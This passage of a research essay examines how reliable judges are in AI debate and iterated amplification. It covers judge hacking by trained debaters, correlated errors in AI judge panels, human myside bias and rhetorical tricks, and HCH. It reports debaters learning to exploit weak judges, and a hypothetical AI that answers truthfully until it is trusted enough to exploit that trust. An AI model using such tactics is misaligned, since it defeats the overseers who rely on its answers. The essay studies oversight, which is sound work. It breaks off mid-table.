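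A stronger judge might also allow a better protocol. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. They limit the critic to 150 words, which may stop it from explaining a subtle error properly. They suggest that a strong enough judge might make longer exchanges safe.

A concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. Solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack everything harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Sometimes the critic agreed with the solution, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A judge as capable as the debaters went wrong in the same way, but more slowly and less severely. This result comes from a single run of each protocol, but it suggests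 that a stronger judge delays judge hacking without preventing it.

A judge as capable as the model is not a complete defence in other settings either. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports that training a language model on its own verdicts, where the judge is exactly as capable as the model, fails when the model has no reference answer to check against.

Researchers disagree on whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found that critics that didn't train alongside the solver were no better than no critic. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by choosing the best of many attempts and found that improving the critic added little.

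All of this evidence comes from AI judges, mostly on mathematics problems with definite answers. A persuasive wrong argument would probably be harder to tell from a right one on questions without definite answers.

### Panels of judges

One remedy for a fallible judge is to use several. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this only if the judges vote independently, are equally competent, are right more often than not, and choose between exactly two answers (*Bridging Dependence*, 2026). *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) calculates that when 14 AI advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time. When the vote is eight to six, the majority is right only 84.5% of the time.

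The conditions are much harder to meet when a debater can choose the subject. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on most subjects but only 40% of the time on the 5% of subjects where they share a misconception. Overall, a single judge is right 87.5% of the time and a panel of 25 about 96%. A stronger single judge who is right 99% of the time on the ordinary subjects, but still 40% on the others, would also reach 96%. If a dishonest debater steers every debate to the subjects where judges share a misconception, either single judge is right 40% of the time and the panel only 15%.

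In his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the AI Security Institute, makes this argument about human juries. He proposes having juries oversee debates, but warns that voting can amplify errors that jurors share. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop the argument in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) and argue that diverse juries may reduce the risk. In the example above, if each juror's weak 5% covered different subjects, the others would outvote her and the panel would almost always be right. Voudouris and his co-authors also think the important test is how a jury judges the worst claim a debater could steer towards. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this, because their panels judged fixed statements.

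AI judges share many mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine AI judges were correlated, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The average was 0.391, which gives

effective number of votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, so no way of choosing among their answers could have corrected those errors.

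*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found an even smaller benefit from combining judges. Its best small AI judge was right 89.55% of the time when marking answers against a reference. The best panel of three from the top five judges improved on that by only 0.06 percentage points. Three judges of about that quality would have reached roughly 97% if their errors were independent, so the three must have made mostly the same mistakes.

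Better ways of combining verdicts can help if only a minority of judges go wrong. One badly faulty judge can distort a panel's average score without limit. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) describes a method that tolerates faults in up to half the panel. With 30% of the verdicts corrupted, three small judges using this method beat the best single judge, a model with about 18 times as many parameters as the three combined. But the method offers no protection when most of the judges share an error.

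### The judge in the debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. According to the UK AISI summary of the sketch, debate would reward the right behaviour if developers also had exploration guarantees (grounds for thinking that training has tried enough alternative strategies), a solution to obfuscated arguments, and "good human input". Good human input is the assumption about judges, and Irving's ε model was partly an attempt to weaken it.

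Marie Buhl, who comments online as marie db, gave two reasons to think the assumption is easier to satisfy with debate than with direct supervision. People can probably evaluate an argument more easily than produce one, and the judge has to settle only one small claim. Buhl concluded that people could probably give good input on more questions through debate than on their own.

A year later, three of the four people who wrote the sketch joined Bowkis and colleagues on a more pessimistic paper about AI agents that do alignment research. The paper focuses on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a different model. Breaking such a task into parts may leave claims that still require this kind of judgment and on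 which experts disagree. Breaking up a task helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to catch than human ones, partly because some won't resemble human mistakes. For example, an agent might give a test of deceptive behaviour a file name that reveals its purpose to the model, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors, but in this case a developer might release a misaligned system before anyone found the mistake.

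They consider improving the judges directly by selecting and training them, designing better review interfaces, or having experts revise their opinions through structured rounds of deliberation. They expect this to fall short because human judgment is fundamentally limited. They don't discuss raising those limits by enhancing people's abilities.

A judge who assessed each piece of evidence correctly could still combine the pieces wrongly. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new AI system is not secretly working against its developers, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers' errors are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, the probability is at least 5%.

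## Whether intelligence protects people from persuasive falsehood

Nobody has yet enhanced a judge's intelligence, but people differ a good deal in intelligence, so psychologists can check whether more intelligent people are harder to mislead. The answer depends on which part of judging they measure.

Suppose an AI system tells the traveller that she can get a passport in two weeks and so can go to Bali next month. To judge this argument well, she has to follow it and spot any flaw, such as the two weeks starting only after an interview with a six-week wait. She also has to check it as hard as she would check an argument for Alaska, even though she would much rather go to Bali. Intelligence helps a lot with following arguments and somewhat with finding flaws, but most of the evidence suggests that it doesn't make people fairer to conclusions they dislike.

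### Understanding an argument and giving in to it

In the 1960s, the American psychologist William McGuire split persuasion into two steps. A person has to take in a message before she can yield to it, so

chance of persuasion = chance of taking in the message × chance of yielding to it once taken in

More able people take in more, but they yield less because they can think of objections. Which effect wins depends on how hard the message is to understand. Here are three invented judges:

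| Judge | Yields to an argument she understands | Persuaded by a simple argument | Persuaded by a technical argument | Persuaded by a very technical argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less able | 60% | 95% × 60% = 57% | 20% × 60% = 12% | 0% × 60% = 0% |
| Average | 40% | 100% × 40% = 40% | 60% × 40% = 24% | 5% × 40% = 2% |
| Very able | 20% | 100% × 20% = 20% | 100% × 20% = 20% | 60% × 20% = 12% |

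In a 1992 meta-analysis of persuasion experiments, Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood found that less intelligent people were easier to influence. This is the pattern in the simple column, and McGuire's account predicts it if most people could understand most of the messages.

An AI debater far more capable than any person might produce false arguments like those in the last column. An ordinary judge would get lost and keep her original opinion, while a much more intelligent judge would follow the argument and might accept it. Extra ability could therefore expose a judge to errors that other people are too confused to make. It protects her only if it increases her resistance to false arguments more than her ability to follow them.

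### Telling true claims from false ones

The largest body of evidence on resistance to falsehood comes from studies of fake news. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether news headlines were true. On average, people were right 68% of the time.

A person who calls every headline false will catch all the fake ones without any skill. The researchers therefore measured the ability to tell true headlines from false ones separately from the tendency to call headlines true. On the ability scale, 0 means guessing, and the average participant scored 1.19. Analytical thinking had an effect of 0.66 on this scale (95% interval 0.52 to 0.81). Formal education had an effect of only 0.07, which wasn't clearly different from zero, so a developer would gain little by choosing judges for their degrees.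 Better-educated people were also slightly more inclined to call headlines true.

The measure of analytical thinking was the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Sultan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is sure what the test measures. High scorers may put in more effort, override their first impressions more often, or know better cues to look for. If effort explains most of the effect, telling judges to slow down might achieve much of what higher intelligence would.

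Factors unrelated to reasoning also mattered. People were better at telling true headlines from false ones when they could see who had published them (an effect of 0.44), and participants recruited through MTurk did better than those from another recruitment site, Lucid (0.60). These comparisons are mostly between different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain part of these effects.

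Familiarity had the largest effect on what people believed. People who recognised a headline were much more likely to call it true, whether or not it was. Only six of the pooled studies measured this, but earlier experiments had found the same effect in people of different cognitive ability. A debater could use this by repeating a false claim, and a more intelligent judge would not obviously be safer.

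A smaller study shows what ability does and doesn't predict in the same people. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, asked 274 American Democrats and Republicans to judge 80 political headlines, half of them true. The researchers also measured myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own opinions. These are some of the correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

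| Trait | Telling true from false | Myside bias |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Intellectual humility | 0.10 | −0.09 |
| Finding nonsense profound | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Belief in conspiracies | −0.14 | 0.01 |

A correlation of 0.30 is modest. If the average participant gets 60% of the headlines right, someone one standard deviation above average on the reflection test would get about 63%. The test measures reflection imperfectly, which weakens the correlation, so the real link is probably somewhat stronger.

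More reflective people showed more myside bias, but the link was not significant. Open-minded thinkers were no less biased either. Intellectually humble people were somewhat less biased, but only once the researchers accounted for party. The bias was large. A participant who accepted half of a set of headlines favouring the other party would accept about three-quarters of equally plausible ones favouring their own.

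Hubeny and colleagues repeated the study with 222 people and claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Reflective people were again better at telling true from false, and again none of the 15 traits they measured had a robust link with myside bias.

### Fairness to unwelcome conclusions

This result fits earlier work. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviews studies in which people generated or rated arguments on subjects such as abortion and university fees. More intelligent people produced more arguments, but their advantage was much smaller when they had to argue against their own side. Students showed myside bias on 15 policy questions, and the bias was no smaller among the more able half on any of them.

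In one experiment, students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash, and 78% wanted the United States to ban it. Other students read the same statistic about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% wanted Germany to ban it. Students above the median in intelligence were just as biased as students below it.

More intelligent people did do better when researchers told them to judge only an argument's logic and ignore whether its statements were true. One such argument is that all things people smoke are good for their health, people smoke cigarettes, and so cigarettes are good for their health. The conclusion is absurd, but it follows from the premises. Stanovich and colleagues explain that intelligence helps people set a belief aside but doesn't help them recognize when they need to. Participants in the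 car experiment were given no cue to do so.

A debate protocol could prompt judges to set aside their prior beliefs. A judge knows that she is supposed to be impartial, and the losing debater has every reason to point out which of her beliefs the other side is relying on. Ability might therefore help more in a debate than in everyday life. This benefit is uncertain, though, because a general instruction to be fair is weaker than an instruction to ignore one particular belief. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges who began with a false belief were still wrong more often than not after hearing the debate.

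The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* lists several other biases that were largely unrelated to intelligence when each person saw only one version of a problem and so couldn't spot the bias by comparing versions. One is anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first figure or impression.

Intelligent people may also be worse at recognizing their own biases. In a 2012 study, West, Meserve and Stanovich examined the bias blind spot, people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. Participants who did better on cognitive tests had larger blind spots, and the size of a person's blind spot generally had no relation to how biased they actually were. According to the study, most other biases either shrink with ability or are unrelated to it. *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the study on this point to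 correct a New Yorker article that took it to mean that clever people are more prone to bias in general. The larger blind spot still matters for oversight, because a judge who is sure of her own fairness may resist the rules that would protect her from her biases.

### Numerate partisans

A more worrying possibility is that able people use their ability to defend what they already believe. The experiments that tested this used small tables of numbers, like the invented one in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*:

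| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so the table slightly favours gun control. People will see this only if they work out the proportions. If they just glance at the number of cities where crime rose, 223 with gun control and 107 without, gun control seems to make crime worse.

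Kahan et al. (2017) found that numerate people were better at reading a table of numbers when the subject was neutral. When the same numbers were about a gun ban, answers split along political lines, and the split was wider among the most numerate. The researchers concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, to reach answers that suited their politics. If so, raising a judge's ability could make her less reliable on any question where she cares about the answer.

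Later studies mostly failed to find the wider split:

- In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, Ballarini and Sloman found that people favoured politically welcome answers, but that numerate people were no worse. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018) prints their exchange with Kahan, in which they concede that theirs was not a direct replication. They could also have had a larger sample and more conservatives.
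- Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) tested 746 people in Western Europe on immigration, fewer than planned. They too found political bias, but no extra polarisation among the highly numerate.
- Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) had a larger sample and fixed its analysis in advance. It did not reproduce the effect.
- Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, used a large, nationally representative sample of Americans and five contentious issues. More numerate people read the tables more accurately whether or not the result suited their politics.

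The last study is the strongest, and it also found that everyone was more accurate when the answer was politically welcome, even after allowing for their prior beliefs. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* calls the science unsettled, and one result points the other way. In Sultan and colleagues' pooled data, more analytical people were better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, but slightly more biased towards headlines that suited their party. The researchers advise caution because the effect is so small. On balance, ability probably makes people more accurate on political questions without reducing their political bias.

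### Rhetoric in debates between AI systems

Most of these studies used headlines, tables and short arguments. Liu and colleagues showed 369 judges debates about detective stories, which are closer to AI oversight. Each of the two sides gave three speeches and could not invent facts. The judges never saw the original story, and they earned an extra 50 cents for choosing the real culprit.

In most of the debates, either the truthful or the untruthful side used one of four rhetorical tricks in its later speeches:

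| Trick | What the debater did | Shift towards that side |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept tying its case to the facts in its opening speech | 9.2 points |
| Fallacies | Repeated a flawed form of reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal language that added nothing | 7.2 points |
| Verbosity | Used more words and detail than the argument needed | 11.1 points |

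None of these shifts was significant by itself, since only about 75 people saw each trick, but together they averaged 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). When the first speaker used the tricks, 67% of judges chose that speaker, compared with 50% when the second speaker used them. The difference of about 17 points is twice the average shift because the average is measured from a neutral position.

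In the unaltered debates, 71% of judges chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used a trick. By that comparison, the tricks helped only the second speaker. This could easily be chance, since the unaltered debates had only 72 judges, but it makes the size of the effect less certain than the average suggests.

The judges were also very bad at the task, picking the culprit about 52% of the time both with the tricks and without them. People with so little idea of the answer are presumably easy to sway, and the same tricks might have less effect on a judge who could tell which argument was better. So higher ability could help indirectly, even if it gave no special resistance to rhetoric.

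Speaking order seemed to matter even more than the tricks. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the researchers used only one order for each of the four stories, putting the truthful side first in two and second in the other two. Judges who explained their verdicts were right 72% and 66% of the time in the two stories where the truthful side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. Those last two stories may have been harder, so the results can't separate the effect of order from the effect of the story.

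After giving their verdicts, judges said which side had seemed more biased. Of the 297 who had read a manipulated debate, 88 (30%) correctly named the manipulative side. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the trick may have protected them, but judges who had already rejected a side might have been more inclined to call it biased. Those who named the manipulative side were also no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). This may be because the truthful side used tricks as often as the untruthful one, so judges who discounted an argument for being wordy, for example, would sometimes have rejected a true one.

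People who had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than those who hadn't. Those who knew a lot about detective puzzles did worse than those who knew little (42% against 58%), though this difference was only just significant. Familiarity with the trick made no difference to how often judges fell for it, which is less surprising given that anchoring also affects professional judges in court. The most confident judges were right less than half the time. The researchers asked judges about their education but did not report results by education level.

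The kind of evidence judges relied on may matter more. Judges who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. In the story of a stolen necklace, 85% of the judges who relied on physical clues, such as heel marks in the carpet, found the culprit. Only 25% of the others did, and several of those who failed suspected a colonel with large pockets. But in another story the judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse, and in the two hardest stories almost no one cited any. Even the judges who relied on physical evidence sided with the debater using the trick 69% of the time. A protocol that directs judges to physical evidence might help in some cases, but nobody has tested it.

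The experiment did not measure intelligence. Each person saw a single debate with no warning about the tricks. Anchoring has shown little relation to intelligence under those conditions, so I expect more intelligent judges to fall for it about as often as others. I am less sure about jargon and fallacies, because a judge who understands the jargon can see that it adds nothing. If a trick works equally well on everyone, it causes a systematic error that choosing different judges would not remove, and Irving's ε would have to be large enough to cover it.

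### People above the measured range

None of this evidence reveals much about people of exceptional ability. In the first study by Hubeny and colleagues, the average score on the reflection test was 4.0 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. A perfect score was therefore only 1.5 standard deviations above average, so the test couldn't distinguish a fairly able participant from an exceptional one. The myside experiments mostly compared the upper and lower halves of groups of university students. If ability in such a group follows a bell curve, the averages of the two halves are only about 1.6 standard deviations apart. Students also vary less in ability than the general population, which can hide a relationship that exists across the full range.

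If accuracy kept rising in a straight line, someone four standard deviations above average on the reflection test, or about one person in 30,000, would judge around 71% of the headlines correctly, compared with 60% for the average participant. That would be a small improvement for such extreme ability. There is no strong reason to expect the trend to hold that far, and actual accuracy could be higher or lower. Able people have also spent years learning things that less able people haven't, and someone whose ability rose in adulthood would not gain that knowledge at once.

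The headlines also weren't written to fool the people who score highest on reasoning tests, whereas AI debaters in training would adapt to whichever judge supplied the reward. An enhanced judge might see through every trick that works on ordinary people and still be fooled by very technical false arguments that only she can follow. McGuire's account allows for this, and experiments with ordinary messages can't rule it out.

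The evidence on myside bias shows no helpful trend to extrapolate to enhanced judges. With 274 participants, the measured correlation of 0.11 between reflection and the bias is compatible with true values from about −0.01 to 0.23, so reflection is unlikely to reduce the bias by more than a trivial amount in people like these. The safest assumption is that an enhanced judge would be as partial as anyone else unless something prompted her to set her beliefs aside. If Stanovich and colleagues are right about why intelligence helped with the cigarette argument, such a prompt would help her more than it would help an ordinary judge. Researchers could test this without enhancing anyone. They could give the same debates, on subjects the participants care about, to people at the very top of the existing range and people near the average, with and without a specific warning about the belief at stake.

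## How capable the human at the bottom of iterated amplification must be

In iterated amplification, developers copy the judgment of a person, called the base human, into every step of the work, whereas a debate judge settles one dispute at the end. The base human's abilities and mistakes therefore spread through the whole system, and anyone planning to improve overseers has to decide how capable she needs to be.

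### How the training works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose iterated amplification for tasks that no person could do or judge alone. One example is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Waiting ten years to see which works better is impractical, and one person's quick impression may be far off. So the person splits the question into smaller ones, such as which design is more useful, which costs less in total and what could go wrong with each, and these are split again. To compare construction costs, someone finds similar projects, estimates what they cost and works out how this one would differ. The person then weighs the answers, which involves value judgments such as how much risk to accept.

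The training has four parts, which run at the same time:

1. The base human takes a question, puts sub-questions to the current AI system, and writes an answer using the replies. The developers record every decision she makes.
2. They train a second model to predict her decisions.
3. This model takes her place and answers many more questions with the AI system's help.
4. They train the AI system to give those answers directly, without splitting the question.

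At first the system's replies are random, so the human effectively works alone, and the system learns only the easy answers she can give. Once the system can supply those answers, she can use them to answer slightly harder questions. The system learns these too, and the process repeats. In each round, the human and the system together need to be only a little better than the system alone.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five puzzles. In one, the system is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after many shuffles. It can split a question about 20 shuffles into two steps, first finding the item's position after 10 shuffles, then finding where an item starting there would be after another 10. The system learned all five puzzles almost as fast as one trained on the right answers, with about twice the computation per question. For each puzzle, it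 needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples.

A hand-written algorithm split up the problems in these experiments, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the results don't show whether people can split up real ones. But if real tasks needed a similar number of human decisions, the base human could be a very unusual person, since one person could make 24,000 decisions at 15 minutes each in about three working years. The researchers expect realistic tasks to need many more decisions.

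Other versions also have the human inspect the system. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one in which she does this whenever the system changes, with the help of copies of it. She then has to recognise a dangerous system as well as split questions sensibly.

### The ideal version

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is Paul Christiano's name for what iterated amplification would produce if every imitation were perfect and the process went on without limit. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), he imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies. The copies form a tree with Hugh at the top, and each branch ends when a copy receives a question he can answer alone. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes described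 HCH as one model of a good answer, namely what a person would say if they had thought for longer and had more resources.

Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes, one for each combination of person and thinking time per copy. Another reader, cousin_it, asked what a tree with ten levels could achieve if each copy had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion copies, which together would think for about three million years. "Depends on the human," Christiano replied. He guessed that the tree could go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, though he said most people were less optimistic.

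cousin_it objected that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people in the tree would be doing all day. Christiano didn't answer in that discussion, but he had raised the problem himself in an earlier essay. If no copy has time to understand general relativity, the understanding has to be spread across many copies, who must somehow write correct sentences about it together. He thought this sounded hard.

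He wants the base human to be "suitably prudent and wise" as well as capable, and hopes that the system will then reflect her considered judgment. But he expects that the more guarded she is, the less the system will be able to do.

### Universality and the threshold

An analogy with computers suggests that enough copies of a human might make up for limited ability. Given enough time and memory, a very simple computer can run any program that a sophisticated one can, as long as it has a few basic operations. Without those operations, extra time doesn't help. If human reasoning is similar, enough copies of a base human above some threshold of ability could match any reasoning, and a cleverer human would only make the tree smaller or faster. Below the threshold, adding copies would eventually stop helping.

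Christiano leans towards thinking that people are above the threshold, but he treats it as an open question. In *Universality and security amplification*, he asks whether enough copies of a deliberately limited human would form arbitrarily smart groups or get stuck. His question doesn't cover knowledge. A group that doesn't know French won't translate it well, however clever its reasoning, so it would have to learn to use dictionaries and translators.

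*Towards formalizing universality*, also by Christiano, tries to define "match any reasoning". He compares a question-answering system A, such as an HCH tree, with another computation C, such as a trained neural network. C's behaviour can imply beliefs even if C never states any. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, then in some sense it knows that the number is prime. Christiano counts every belief one could reasonably ascribe to C in this way.

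A then dominates C if an observer who learns what both of them believe would side with A:

observer's estimate of X, given the beliefs of A and C = observer's expectation of A's estimate of X, given the same information

If A dominates C, and A puts the chance that a bridge will fail at 30% while C puts it at 60%, the observer settles on 30%, because she thinks A has already taken into account whatever C has noticed. A is universal if, for every C, a version of A with only slightly more resources than C dominates C.

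This definition of universality depends on the observer, because a universal system has to know everything the observer knows. A debate judged by Alice therefore can't be universal from Christiano's point of view unless he thinks Alice knows everything he does. So a base human could be intelligent enough and still fail the test for lack of knowledge.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that the people Christiano has in mind would meet the threshold. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he imagines copies who each work for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can understand algebra by the evening. He asks how they would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how a function curves without writing out the full table of its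 second derivatives. He chose this example because he thinks no everyday metaphor would let someone without calculus use the method in an engineering design.

He can see one way for the copies to succeed. Each could follow small rules that mean nothing to her, like a part in a computer, and the understanding would be in the program they jointly ran. The philosopher John Searle described a man who produces fluent Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese. But this would defeat the purpose of using humans, because a copy's good intentions apply only to what she understands, and none of these copies could tell whether the invention served good or bad ends.

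Yudkowsky's other argument is more directly about how capable the human must be. Suppose a network plays Go a little better when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Training it to imitate its own longer runs, with no outside score to learn from, can't take it past that point. He concluded that amplification works only if the thing being amplified would become very smart if it ran for long enough. He wasn't sure that any number of people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would invent the wheel. He was much less worried about a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano.

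Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting the human think for as long as she likes. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person has only a short time. He also did not claim that well-meaning parts always make a well-meaning whole. He plans to add ability at each round without creating any process that pursues the wrong goal. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be divided up, and wanted to settle this with experiments on simple tasks where they expected different results.

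Time and ability are partly interchangeable. If the base human learned ten times as fast as an ordinary person, her copies could learn in one day concepts that take an ordinary person ten. Ordinary copies could use the same concepts if each had ten days instead of one. Extra ability would be essential only for concepts that ordinary people can't grasp in any amount of time and can't break into parts they can grasp.

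The AI system may need more human work to imitate than is practical, though. Yudkowsky tentatively estimated that it could take 14 million days of work to expose an imitator that was almost always right but sometimes slipped in harmful answers. A handful of exceptional people couldn't supply that much data. Christiano thought a better method would need only a few samples for each bad imitator.

Yudkowsky also gave a reason not to worry too much about small differences in ability. He said he would largely trust an imitation that was exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent. He was far more worried about an imitation that could merely pass for human, since it might differ from a person in ways nobody could detect.

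### Insights that may not divide

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu discusses Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for sudden insights. A friend once asked him about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan gave a continued fraction (a fraction nested inside further fractions) that solved the whole class of such problems. He said he knew as soon as he heard the question that the answer was a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one.

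Checking an answer is easy. With 288 houses, the special one is number 204, because the numbers from 1 to 203 add up to 20,706 and so do those from 205 to 288. Zhu accepts that people reasoning in explicit steps can verify Ramanujan's results, as mathematicians have done for most of the nearly 3,900 he compiled. But Zhu sees no reason to expect such steps to reproduce the intuitions behind the results, and he thought universality probably requires reproducing them.

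Wei Dai suggested in reply that HCH would have to take apart an AI system that reasoned like Ramanujan, find out why its methods worked, and use them. He thought this was plausible but might take a great deal of resources. If HCH needed far more than the system it was trying to match, it would not be universal in Christiano's sense.

Christiano answers that a universal reasoner may rely on an intuition simply because it works. If a system's hunches have proved correct whenever anyone has checked them, a copy in the tree can ask about that record and trust the next hunch. The base human then needs to be good at weighing evidence, a much more common talent than Ramanujan's. This fails if the system has goals of its own and gives true answers only until it has earned enough trust to exploit. To detect that, the copies have to know what is happening inside the system.

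Some skills may be impossible to split into smaller tasks. Christiano gave the extreme example of a person who listens to a string of ones and zeros, one per second, and responds according to a rule that she can't describe. Her responses to short strings reveal nothing about her responses to longer ones. If each copy lives for a day, no number of copies can respond correctly to a string that takes a day and a second. Christiano thought this would matter most if the hidden rule contained knowledge about how to act effectively, such as how to make good predictions. A more intelligent base human would help only if she could describe the rule or take in the string faster.

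### How much each copy sees

William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, noticed that people were using one name for two different schemes. In the first, each copy of the human, whom Saunders calls a high-bandwidth overseer, gets between 15 minutes and a day and may read as much of the material as she can. She mainly has to be trying to help, and she can use skills that she couldn't explain, such as a translator's feel for a sentence. But she also has to split hard problems into pieces that one copy can finish in the time allowed, and she might read something that corrupts her, such as blackmail or a clever argument for sabotage. One corrupted copy could pass it to others, and this becomes more likely as the number of copies grows.

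The second scheme, which Christiano thought more likely to work at scale, limits each copy to very small inputs. The idea is that a harmful message needs a certain complexity, so a copy who is given only simple fragments never sees one. Christiano felt fairly safe with about 10⁸ possible inputs and unsafe with 10³⁰. Saunders estimated that this range corresponds to between 10 and 38 words of typical English. Ten people each writing a new test message every 30 seconds could produce about two million a year, and Christiano thought it would be feasible to check whether 100 million random messages included an attack.

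These low-bandwidth overseers lose a lot of ability. For example, someone who sees only fragments of a sentence cannot translate it well, and Christiano accepts this loss. He is more optimistic about recognising pictures, after playing three rounds of a game like Irving and Askell's pixel game. He reasons that if an honest player can defend "this is a cat" down to a single pixel, a tree of copies who each see very little should together be able to recognise the cat.

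Saunders points out that with so few inputs, developers could write down the human's response to each one and replace her with the resulting table. Any reason to doubt that a tree of lookup tables could solve a problem is therefore also a reason to doubt that low-bandwidth humans could. The table also makes individual brilliance less important. At 30 seconds per entry, 100 million entries would take about 400 years of full-time work, so a thousand people could finish in five months and then discuss the difficult entries.

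Someone still has to design a way of splitting problems that works when each copy sees only a sentence or two, and exceptional people would matter for that design work. In Saunders's example of how it can go wrong, a tree has to decide what its user wants done, and splits this into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" This harmless-looking split produces an action chosen to score as high as possible on an imperfect description of the user's values. Christiano thought it conceivable that a sufficiently paranoid person could already avoid such traps, but he mainly hoped that researchers would come to understand them better.

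### Testing whether people can divide problems

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can solve hard problems by splitting them among workers who each see a small part. Ought, a research organisation, tried to test it with human participants. Saunders illustrates the difficulty by asking whether someone could solve a textbook mathematics problem in 15 minutes by delegating to people who don't understand the material and have only 15 minutes each with the book. Ought later moved to factored evaluation, in which people divide up the work of judging an answer instead of producing one. This is an easier goal, and Zhu's argument about Ramanujan mostly doesn't apply to it.

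Other results are discouraging for informal questions. GPT-4's list of research questions didn't make Recchia and colleagues' freelancers more accurate, and in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a weaker model's questions didn't separate right answers from wrong ones on very hard problems. Both tests used only one level of questions, so they are weak evidence about deep trees, where further copies could help with each question.

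Formal mathematics is the main exception, since Lean's kernel can check even a very long proof one small step at a time, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But someone first had to find the proof and write it in a form that divides perfectly into small steps.

### Errors in a tree of copies

Even if a problem divides well, the copies will make mistakes. In Christiano and colleagues' puzzles, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting because a right answer at one level needed several right answers from the level below.

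Suppose an answer depends on 100 steps, all of which have to be right. If the base human gets each step wrong 1% of the time, the chance that the answer is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A base human with an error rate of 0.1% raises it to 90%. A better tree can do even more. Let three copies of the ordinary human attempt each step independently and take the majority. A step now fails only if at least two copies get it wrong:

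3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

The whole answer is then right 97% of the time. Three ordinary copies together do better than one copy who is ten times as reliable, but they take three times as much work.

That calculation assumes that the copies' errors are independent, which is a strange thing to assume about copies of the same person reading the same question. Here is what happens when all three copies make some of their errors together:

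| Share of errors common to all three copies | Ordinary human (1% errors), majority of three | Better human (0.1% errors), majority of three |
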